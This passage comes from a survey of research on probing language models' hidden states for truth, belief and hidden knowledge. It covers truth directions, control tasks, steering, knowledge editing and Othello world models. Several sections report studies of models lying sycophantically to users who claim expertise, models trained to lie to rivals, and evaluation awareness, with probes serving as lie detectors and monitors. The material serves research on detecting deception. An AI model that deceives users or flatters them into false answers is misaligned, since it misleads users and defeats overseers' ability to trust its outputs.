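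Asking the model to judge the statement also changed the direction. When "Is the following correct?" came before a simple fact, the truth direction was nearly at right angles to the one for the fact alone. The new direction also generalized better. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts when the model was given only the statements, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 when it was asked to judge them. Perhaps the model usually doesn't work out whether a sum is right unless it is asked to.

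When a probe fails on unfamiliar wording, the cause may be the probe or the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the probe by training new ones on text altered with typos, changed word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like what the model had seen in training. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's probes started with an AUC of at least 0.96 and then declined. Asking the model directly whether each statement was true worked worse, with a decline about 40% steeper. The brittleness is therefore at least partly in the model, though its hidden states were somewhat steadier than its answers.

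### One truth direction or many

Researchers have disagreed about whether models have a single truth direction or separate ones for different subjects. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both. They collected statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction, and ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one type in Llama 3.3 70B worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on statements like "A triangle has three sides" could also classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true.

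These probes mostly failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or maths question without context, then asked it again with an introduction from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie and compared these cases with ones where the model kept its original answer. Probes trained on the five types had an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

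Some of these "lies" may have been changes of mind, since an expert's opinion is evidence. If the model came to accept the expert's answer, a probe for its beliefs should not have detected a lie. A probe trained on the sycophantic examples themselves detected them almost perfectly, so the hidden states clearly differed when the model deferred to the user. But that difference could reflect deference rather than a belief that the answer was wrong.

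Ying and colleagues also told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. Probes for the five types again scored near chance. If the probes had tracked only literal truth, we would expect scores well below 0.5, because the labels were reversed. The instruction to pretend seems to have changed the pattern itself.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it worked on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training data fail to reveal it. They are right if a truth direction is any direction that separates true from false, but their result doesn't show that the model has one general marker for truth. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The model uses the first to mark facts, with (2, 0) for true and (−2, 0) for false, and the second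 to mark sycophancy, with (0, 2) for honest answers and (0, −2) for sycophantic ones. A probe that adds the two numbers can classify all four cases correctly by the sign of the sum, even if the model never combines them.

Ying and colleagues looked for narrower directions by training a probe on all the data, removing its direction from the hidden states, and training another on what was left. Repeating this gave several general directions, each at right angles to the others. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the type of data. After removing the general directions, the researchers still found others that worked well on one type of truth and were close to chance on the rest. They also found directions of intermediate generality, which worked on some types and failed on others.

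Post-training also affected the layout. Probes for factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though it could equally be a result of the sycophancy.

### Checking what else a probe may have learned

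A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, using the hidden states only to tell one sentence from another. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. Researchers keep the hidden states but replace the real labels with random ones. For example, they might give each city a random label and use it for every sentence about that city. The model can't have represented these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising the cities. If a probe scores 95% on truth and 60% on the random labels, its selectivity is the difference, 35 points. If it scored 95% and 90%, its accuracy on truth would reflect its own ability to memorise much more than what the model represents.

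Control tasks don't detect when a statement's wording reveals whether it is true. Garg therefore trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences in Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. These classifiers performed close to chance on most of the datasets, but were 97% to 99% accurate on comparisons between numbers, presumably because a sentence that starts with a large number and says "larger" is usually true. High probe accuracy on those sentences is therefore little evidence that the hidden states represent truth.

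Garg calls the text-only score the floor, and measures how far a probe closes the gap between the floor and a perfect score:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

When Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, it was 49% accurate. Marks and Tegmark's probe was 97% accurate, which means it made 94% fewer errors. Wording cues that work for number comparisons don't help with Spanish translations, so transfer between subjects is much better evidence for a truth direction than accuracy within one subject.

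The same check affects other evidence about what models represent. The spelling of place names alone predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61, although probes on Llama-2 closed 63% to 77% of the remaining gap. For the model that learned Othello, a classifier given who had placed each disc, but not the captures, identified black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for a simple linear probe. When Garg used the probe to classify squares as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, it reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%. That result supports the claim that the model represents the board, but some other probe results that seemed to support it do not.

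Sometimes a probe's training data can't separate truth from something that always accompanies it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit to report correctly to allies and incorrectly to rivals. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model was supposed to give are the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained such a probe on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probe's AUC for the true bit was 0.006.

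A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.0 on the same hidden states, so the true bit could still be read from them, even though someone monitoring the model with the original probe might conclude that the model had hidden the truth from itself. The second probe had more data, including correctly labelled conversations with rivals, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so it may have found only a copy of the input. Still, an AUC far below 0.5 is poor evidence that the truth is gone, because it shows that the probe is reading something strongly related to the truth.

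A probe's result can depend more on the wording of the prompts than on the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure this by subtracting a model's average hidden state on ordinary prompts from its average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 pairings, keeping the task text the same. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between model size and apparent evaluation awareness ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wording. A researcher who used just one pair could therefore have concluded that evaluation awareness increases with model size or that it decreases.

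Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in Noël's scores. Directions from different wordings were about 68 degrees apart on average, while directions from the same wording were almost identical even when the tasks differed. The test data also had a problem, because a classifier that only counted words could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.993. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings, even on generous assumptions, whereas most studies use one.

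Researchers build truth directions by the same subtraction, but Noël didn't test them. They may be less vulnerable, because a true statement and a false one can appear in otherwise identical prompts, whereas a prompt that announces a test has to differ from one that doesn't. But Poulis and colleagues saw a change when they added "Is the following correct?", which suggests that the wording of the prompt can affect truth directions too.

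### Steering and erasure

A probe can pass all of these checks and still read something the model never uses. To test for use, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In erasure, they remove whatever part of the hidden state lies along the direction. If $u$ is the direction scaled to a length of 1, then

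$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

In the example, the direction $u = (1, 0)$ worked on both plain and negated sentences. "Burundi lies south of Rwanda" has the state (1, 1). Steering by −2 along $u$ changes this to (−1, 1), which the probe classifies as false. Erasing $u$ instead changes it to (0, 1), which the probe classifies as neither true nor false. If the model then sends drivers north from Kigali to Bujumbura, it was probably using $u$.

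Marks and Tegmark tested their directions by asking a model whether a statement was true, altering the hidden states, and checking whether the answer changed. A changed answer is evidence that the model uses the direction, but the direction might only control whether the model says "true" or "false". A change in the driver's route would be better evidence, because the route depends on where Burundi is and doesn't contain either word.

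Some directions turn out to do nothing at all. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this can happen in probes that predict a quantity, such as a year of birth. They describe the hidden states using directions that vary independently of each other. The weight a probe gives to each one is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is how closely that direction varies with the quantity, σ² is how much it varies overall, λ is the strength of regularisation and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4, and another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without regularisation their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe relies mostly on a direction that hardly varies and may be related to the quantity only by chance. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

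Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 by asking it to complete "was born in 19" for various people. For someone born in the 1920s, they replaced the part of the hidden state along the probe's direction with the corresponding part for someone born in the 1980s. With an unregularised probe, this didn't bring the predicted decade any closer to the 1980s. With the best regularised probe, it roughly halved the squared error. That was nearly as good as using a direction trained specifically to change the answer, and the two directions were fairly similar.

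The unregularised probe did badly on new names, so an ordinary held-out test would have given reason to doubt it. But in a small artificial network, an unregularised probe passed the held-out test easily and its direction still had almost no effect. A probe that predicts new cases well may therefore have found a direction the network doesn't use. The mathematics doesn't directly cover logistic probes, which most truth research uses, and nobody seems to have done the equivalent experiment on them.

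Ying and colleagues tested whether their truth directions affected answers to 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the right answer and to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one type of data increased the difference in log-probability by 0.05 on average, which raises the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5%. Steering along the general direction reduced the difference by 0.07.

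These effects are small, and steering mostly strengthened answers that the model already favoured. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the general direction, because Ying and colleagues extracted it from data that included sycophancy but tested it on plain factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Still, the result is awkward for anyone hoping to find a single representation of belief, because the general direction worked for every kind of truth but did not help the model answer correctly, and the directions that seemed to help worked for only one kind.

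Erasure experiments have had similar results. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B suppressed a true answer and gave a false one. Erasing the direction that a truth probe used never restored the true answer, while erasing the direction for the false word restored it 11 times. The second result shows how to stop a model from saying a particular word, which is very different from changing what it believes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of probe and concluded that only one gave directions that were robust, carried over to new data and affected the model's output.

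If erasing a truth direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, that doesn't show that the model makes no use of truth, because it may encode the same information several times. Ying and colleagues removed one general truth direction and found another that worked nearly as well. Successful steering can mislead too, because pushing a hidden state far outside its normal range may trigger behaviour unrelated to how the model usually works. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying in values that the model had produced for another person.

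### Where a fact is and where it can be changed

If each fact had its own place in a model's parameters, researchers could find that place, edit it, and change the model's answers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding the place helps with editing.

Researchers have located facts in a language model with a method called causal tracing. In one example, the model is given "The Space Needle is in the city of" and assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92%. When researchers add random noise to the words "Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.1%. They then run the noisy version again but restore the original values at a few layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers must carry information about where the Space Needle is.

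They changed facts with an editing method called ROME, which alters the parameters of one layer so that the model gives a new answer. For 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, edits did not work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact, although one would expect them to. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

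Part of the reason may be that ROME averaged over 96% success at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that information builds up across many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where a fact passes through the model, which is not necessarily the best place to change it.

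Later work supports the idea that edits override facts without replacing them. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes an edit that made a model say Elon Musk was born in Germany. Before the edit, signs of "South Africa" first appeared among the model's likely next words at layer 39. After it, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24, so the model didn't process the new answer like a normally learned fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that the original facts survive editing, and that edits work partly by exploiting attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) traced most of the shift towards the new answer to attention in the middle and later layers.

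Edited models also do badly at combining the new fact with others. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), GPT-2 XL edited with ROME answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly, but only 12.5% of questions that needed a further step. For example, a model might say that Musk was born in Germany, but not that he was born in the country whose capital is Berlin. Dispositionalists would say that such a model has hardly begun to believe the new claim. Representationalists can agree, since whatever the edit added changes one answer but little of the reasoning that a belief should affect.

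This may depend on how the model is built. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied a model with a separate memory of many distinct sites. When the model recalled a fact, a single site carried 93% to 98% of the weight, and interfering with other sites left recall intact. The model went back to the same site when it needed the fact for the second step of a longer question. Ramsey, Stich and Garon could find no separate part of their network that stored the belief that fish have eggs, but in this model they could have identified the site that stored such a fact.

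## When a probe finds the fact but the answers do not show it

Researchers say that a model has hidden knowledge when measurements of its internal states indicate that it knows more than its outputs show. To work out how much is hidden, they need to measure internal and expressed knowledge in the same units. *Inside-Out* proposed a way to do this.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

On the definition in *Inside-Out*, a model knows the answer to a question to the degree that it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers list plausible answers to a question $q$, give each a score, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. Then

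$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The full definition averages this over every way of phrasing the question, and knowledge is perfect if every pair is in the right order under every phrasing. $K$ is close to AUC, but it only compares answers to the same question. A score that was high for easy questions and low for hard ones could have a good AUC on a set of answers to different questions, because easy questions get more right answers, but it would not raise $K$.

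The result depends on where the scores come from. *Inside-Out* used three external scores, which need only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability that the model would generate the answer. The second adjusts this probability for length, so that long names don't score lower just for being long. The third, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "correct" when it is given the question with a proposed answer and asked whether that answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any external score.

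For example, one question for Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

| Score | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
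|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

By this definition the probe shows perfect knowledge. But it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, and "Volvo" 0.080. An ordinary classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would therefore label all six answers wrong. A perfect $K$ shows only that the hidden states rank the right answer above the others, and a model could do that without believing the answer.

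The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe beat every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models could often classify an answer as correct even when they were unlikely to produce it.

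### Answers that a thousand samples miss

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Choosing better among the samples cannot help when none of them is correct. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time, and letting the probe pick from the samples raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

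The thousand samples were all replies to the same prompt, which asked only for a name. The definition requires many phrasings of each question, but *Inside-Out* used one per question to save computation. A dispositionalist would object that repeating one prompt does not show how the model responds to other phrasings.

Other questions do bring out facts that a plain question misses. Calderon and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the answer, and counted a fact as encoded if the model could then supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed the stricter test of knowledge, with its direct and reversed questions, on about a quarter to a third of them. Letting reasoning models think first recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests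 that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Calderon and colleagues propose that some apparent hidden knowledge consists of facts that the right prompt would elicit. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning unlocks answers to simple factual questions that were "otherwise effectively unreachable", and Gekhman was the lead author of *Inside-Out*. (Reasoning has a cost too, since a model that invents facts along the way is more likely to end up with a false answer.)

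Whether a fact the model holds appears in its answer can also depend on the format of the prompt. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. They then copied the hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. The model chose the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs per model.

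Ruscio and Thompson also give a reason for caution about which facts are hidden. When a model failed, a trained probe could still read the correct first token in 27% to 31% of cases, against 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. Two other methods of reading the hidden states had broadly similar success rates, but often on different questions. All three methods succeeded on only 10% to 16% of the failures, and Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating readability as belief.

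### A verdict lost at the threshold

The small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions always scored YES above NO, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Villuri and colleagues found that this difference in scores, the logit margin, had an AUC of 0.89 with no probe and no training, compared with 0.96 for a probe. The model's knowledge therefore seems less hidden than its answers alone would suggest.

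Six invented margins show how this can happen:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 2.7 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.0 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.2 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 1.5 | YES | NO |

The normal threshold is zero, so the model outputs YES six times and gets three right. Moving the threshold to 2.5 corrects two answers and raises accuracy to 83%. The AUC is 8/9 in both cases because the order of the margins hasn't changed.

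Villuri and colleagues did the same with the real margins, whose average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. They chose a threshold using 29 of their 30 argument structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled examples, only the assumption that half the conclusions are valid.

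Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin moved to zero, and accuracy rose to 81%. The order of the margins stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.79), so the examples seem mainly to have shifted the margins relative to the threshold and to have taught the model little logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90%, about the same as the probe.

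The same pattern appeared across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, with answers becoming less accurate as the average margin moved further from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). Post-training doesn't seem to be the cause, since the small model's base version already leaned heavily towards YES. The probe had less of an advantage over the margin in larger models. With 4 billion parameters, the margin's AUC was 0.979 and the probe's was 0.989. An 8-billion-parameter model failed in another way, by giving 113 replies that contained neither YES nor NO.

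### Three regimes and a maze

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance.

| Regime | Logit margin | Probe | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks cases well | Ranks cases well | Move the threshold or change the prompt |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks cases well | Read or alter the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None |

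"Concealed" means that the hidden states contain a verdict that the scores for YES and NO don't reflect. The word doesn't imply an intention to hide something, unlike when it describes models that researchers train to conceal things.

Villuri and colleagues also tested their method where there might be no hidden knowledge, because a method that always found some would be useless. They described an ant's path across a grid, such as three units left and then two up, and asked whether it ended at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone could not reveal whether it was correct. Probes given only the proposed position had an AUC of exactly 0.5. The logic questions lacked this safeguard. A probe given a conclusion without its premises still had an AUC of 0.82, presumably because some invalid conclusions sounded odd.

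The model again answered YES to every question. On paths of four to six steps, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so there was almost no signal to detect. On paths of two or three steps, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70. These shorter paths are the closest the study comes to the concealed regime, but the signal is still weak.

The regimes describe a model's response to one prompt, before it has written anything. A model that can't track a long path this way might still follow it by writing out the steps. In the logic task, the probe was somewhat better than the margin, which suggests that a small part of the verdict was concealed, but the model did about as well as the probe once it could reason. The model may have worked out some verdicts while reasoning, rather than just revealing ones it already had. Either way, "concealed" seems too strong for information that the model can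 express given more room to answer.

### Why the two studies disagree

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. However, *Inside-Out* also used output scores and still found a large gap between them and the probe's results.

The two results look further apart than they are because they are in different units. In the smallest model, Villuri and colleagues' probe beat the margin by 0.076, which is 9% of the margin's AUC. That is not far from the 14% that *Inside-Out* found for Llama, though $K$ and AUC are only roughly comparable. The much larger gap for Gemma is the one that needs an explanation.

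A misplaced threshold can't be the explanation, because $K$, like AUC, depends only on the order of the scores. *Inside-Out* also included a comparison with a logit margin, because P(True) is a logit margin converted into a probability.

P(True) may, however, be a poor version of that margin. The prompt asked the model to reply A for a correct answer and B for an incorrect one. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can confuse a model badly. With one arrangement of letters, the margin of their 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. P(True) was the best external score in *Inside-Out*, so the letters cannot have done that much harm there, but asking for YES or NO might have narrowed the gap.

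The tasks also differ. A logic prompt contains everything needed to judge the conclusion, and the reply is a single word. To say who married an obscure person, a model must retrieve a name from its parameters, and the probability of that name depends on more than whether it is right. For instance, a model may give common words a higher probability whatever the question. Ruscio and Thompson found that in 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average hidden state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and that this bias was related to word frequency. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of the failures, so frequency is at most a small part of the problem.

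Villuri and colleagues compared their probes with classifiers given only the text. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted whether it was correct at least as well as a probe did, mostly because bad answers tended to be fragments. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which offer fewer such clues, but the paper compares its probe only with the model's own output probabilities, so it can't rule out that the text helped the probe. The 40% is best understood as the gap between a trained probe and three ways of asking. A threshold error doesn't fully explain that gap, but other ways of asking might close much of it.

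### Knowledge and prediction in multiple-choice questions

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe learned to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the option the model would choose. In the later layers, the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions, so the knowledge probe could pick one option and the prediction probe another from the same hidden state.

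The size of the gap varied widely by subject. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 57% of the time and the knowledge probe 76%. On questions designed to expose stereotypes about age, the figures were 60% and 89%. But on university-level and school science questions, the knowledge probe was only 0.2 percentage points better than the model.

The tests of knowledge showed surprisingly little hidden knowledge, given what *Inside-Out* found. One reason may be that multiple-choice questions display the answer, and recognising it is easier than producing it. The knowledge probe may also have learned patterns specific to each test. In about half of the stereotype questions, the correct option is that the text doesn't give the answer. Llama chose that option far too rarely, and a probe trained on the answer key could learn to favour it without detecting any belief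 about the people in the question.

Park and colleagues then adjusted the hidden states so that the prediction signal matched the knowledge signal. Llama's accuracy rose to as much as 74% on TruthfulQA and 77% on the age questions. This shows that the prediction direction affects the answer, but not that the model already had the knowledge, because the adjustment copies the trained probe's output into the part of the hidden state that controls the answer. If the probe had learned patterns specific to the test, the adjustment would pass them on to the model. Directions from one dataset often failed on another, which fits this explanation, although TruthfulQA directions helped somewhat with the age questions.

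Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared how well probes and models' own answers classify user requests. They gave four models 920 requests and asked whether each one needed outside information, whether it needed any calculation or comparison, and whether it would change anything in the world, such as by making a booking. Probes got all three right for 93% to 95% of the requests. The models' own answers did so for only 54% to 69%.

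Much of this gap has little to do with hidden states, because classifiers that saw only the text of the requests scored 83% to 86%. These classifiers and the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had instructions and four examples. Some labels also followed conventions that take practice to apply, such as counting "Find a hotel" as only looking for information even if the user probably meant to book. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes scored about 60% and the text classifiers under 40%, so the hidden states did contain some extra information. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal and that they didn't test whether the models use this information.

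### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

All of these probes learned from labels, but for individual facts it is implausible that the knowledge they detect came from whoever wrote the labels. The probe in *Inside-Out* learned from about 2,000 questions, which the researchers filtered to avoid overlap with the test. A linear probe has only one weight for each number in the hidden state, and it can't have learned who wrote a book that never appeared in its training data. Unless the wording gave the answer away, that information came from the model.

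The probe's standard of correctness could still have come from its labels rather than from the model. Suppose a hidden state records only how strongly a question and an answer are associated. The probe could learn from its labels that strongly associated answers are usually correct, and so separate correct answers from incorrect ones even if the model doesn't. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives some support to this worry. It found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something stored, and that false answers based on strong associations can look much like true ones. But association can't fully explain the Volvo example, where the model favoured BMW and the probe ranked it second to last.

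A probe may also detect something about the question that has little to do with the particular model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes on its own, partly because two models were both right or both wrong on about three quarters of the questions or more. On questions where only one of two models was right, probes on a model's own states did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. $K$ is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares candidate answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't favour one answer over another.

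Refuting the objection shows only that the information is in the model. A tree's rings also contain information about past droughts, which a forester can read after studying enough labelled samples, but nobody concludes that the tree knows about the droughts.

### What the two accounts say about each regime

A dispositionalist could not attribute a belief to the model from the 1,200 YES answers alone, but the other results are a reason to reconsider. The model answered mostly correctly after seeing four worked examples, and its ranking of the conclusions was largely in place before it saw them. By Schwitzgebel's rough guide, the original prompt looks like an excusing condition, because the failure stops when the prompt improves. Even without a better prompt, asking repeatedly at a temperature of 1 would reveal some of the disposition. In the invented example, a model choosing between YES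 and NO would say NO to the valid conclusion (margin 4.1) only 2% of the time, but to the invalid one (margin 1.5) about 18% of the time.

A representationalist can come to a similar verdict, because the information reaches the scores that determine the answer. Villuri and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states, so they haven't shown that the pattern their probe reads affects those scores. Still, on both accounts, the miscalibrated model can count as having something like a belief about many of the conclusions.

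The accounts also agree that in the absent regime the model has no belief about where the ant is. It might work out the position step by step if asked, but being able to find something out isn't the same as already believing it.

Dispositionalists and representationalists disagree about a signal that no prompt, worked example or reasoning brings out. A dispositionalist who goes by behaviour wouldn't count it as a belief, while a representationalist would do so only if the model used it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected these errors with an AUC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether an error would spoil the final answer. The models may still have used the signal, since a signal that was equally strong for every planted error couldn't predict which ones would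 matter. But the probes' success at detecting errors isn't evidence of use, so it gives a representationalist no grounds for attributing a belief either.

If the signal affects some of the model's output, a dispositionalist can count that behavior toward belief. Suppose a model answers "Uganda" however it is asked which country lies south of Rwanda. It also has a representation of the right answer, Burundi, which a probe can read and which makes the model choose the correct time zone for a trip south to Bujumbura. A representationalist could say that the model believes Burundi lies to the south but fails to say so. A dispositionalist would say that the model has only a small part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up this belief, and would probably not call that believing it.

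It isn't clear that anyone has found a fact that a probe can detect but no prompt can elicit. No finite set of prompts can rule out all the others, and *Inside-Out* used only one prompt per question to draw its 1,000 samples. For the 9% of questions whose correct answers never appeared in those samples, a dispositionalist would want to test the model with other kinds of question. A representationalist would want to test whether changing the hidden state that the probe reads affects the model's behavior.

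## When answers are reliable but no clean representation is found

A model can also answer well even when researchers fail to find the fact inside it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. Children learn to add 27 and 64 by adding 7 and 4, writing down 1 and carrying 1 to the tens. If the model does the same, part of its hidden state should record whether there is a carry. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for that part. They ran the model on sums like 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and 18 + 11, which doesn't, and copied the hidden state's value along one direction from the second run into the first. If that direction held the carry, the model should have answered 81 instead of 91. The standard search method, which can rotate the space of hidden states but not stretch it, found no direction that consistently changed the answer this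 way.

A result like this has at least four possible explanations. The model may encode the fact in a form that the method can't detect. It may compute the fact only when a question requires it. It may get its answers from many partial rules, none of which amounts to the fact. Or the questions may be so easy that a model can answer them without the fact. This last explanation is implausible for addition, since the sum of two two-digit numbers can take any of 179 values, but it is a serious possibility for other tasks.

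### Othello and the wrong pair of concepts

A probe can fail because it was trained to detect the wrong thing, as happened with the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip lines of each other's discs to their own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that linear probes were poor at telling whether a square was black, white or empty, while more complicated probes did well. This suggested that the network encoded the board in a non-linear form.

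*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler explanation, which is that the network encodes whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

| Method | Squares classified correctly, at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the likeliest state of each square at that point in a game | 62% |
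| Linear probe for black, white and empty | 75% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white and empty | 99% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours and empty | 99.6% |

An example with two numbers shows why the choice of concepts matters. Suppose the first number is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and the second is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black if the numbers are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white if they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). On a graph, these four points are the corners of a square, with matching colours diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate black from white. A linear probe could still identify empty squares on the board. Roughly half the squares are empty over a whole game, so a probe that identified those and got half the disc colours right by chance would score about 75%, as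 the real probe did.

The network also uses this encoding. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the hidden states, the predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.7 without the change. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

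Friedman and Duede see the Othello result as a warning that probes can reflect researchers' own concepts. A probe can also fail when those concepts differ from the ones the model uses. If a model sorted claims by what experts believe, a truth probe would do badly on the claims experts get wrong, even if the model represented expert opinion clearly.

### Features that form a circle

Some features need more than one direction. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found such a feature in a network that learned to navigate Manhattan from lists of taxi moves. The feature, which they call a goal compass, encodes which way the destination lies from the taxi's current position.

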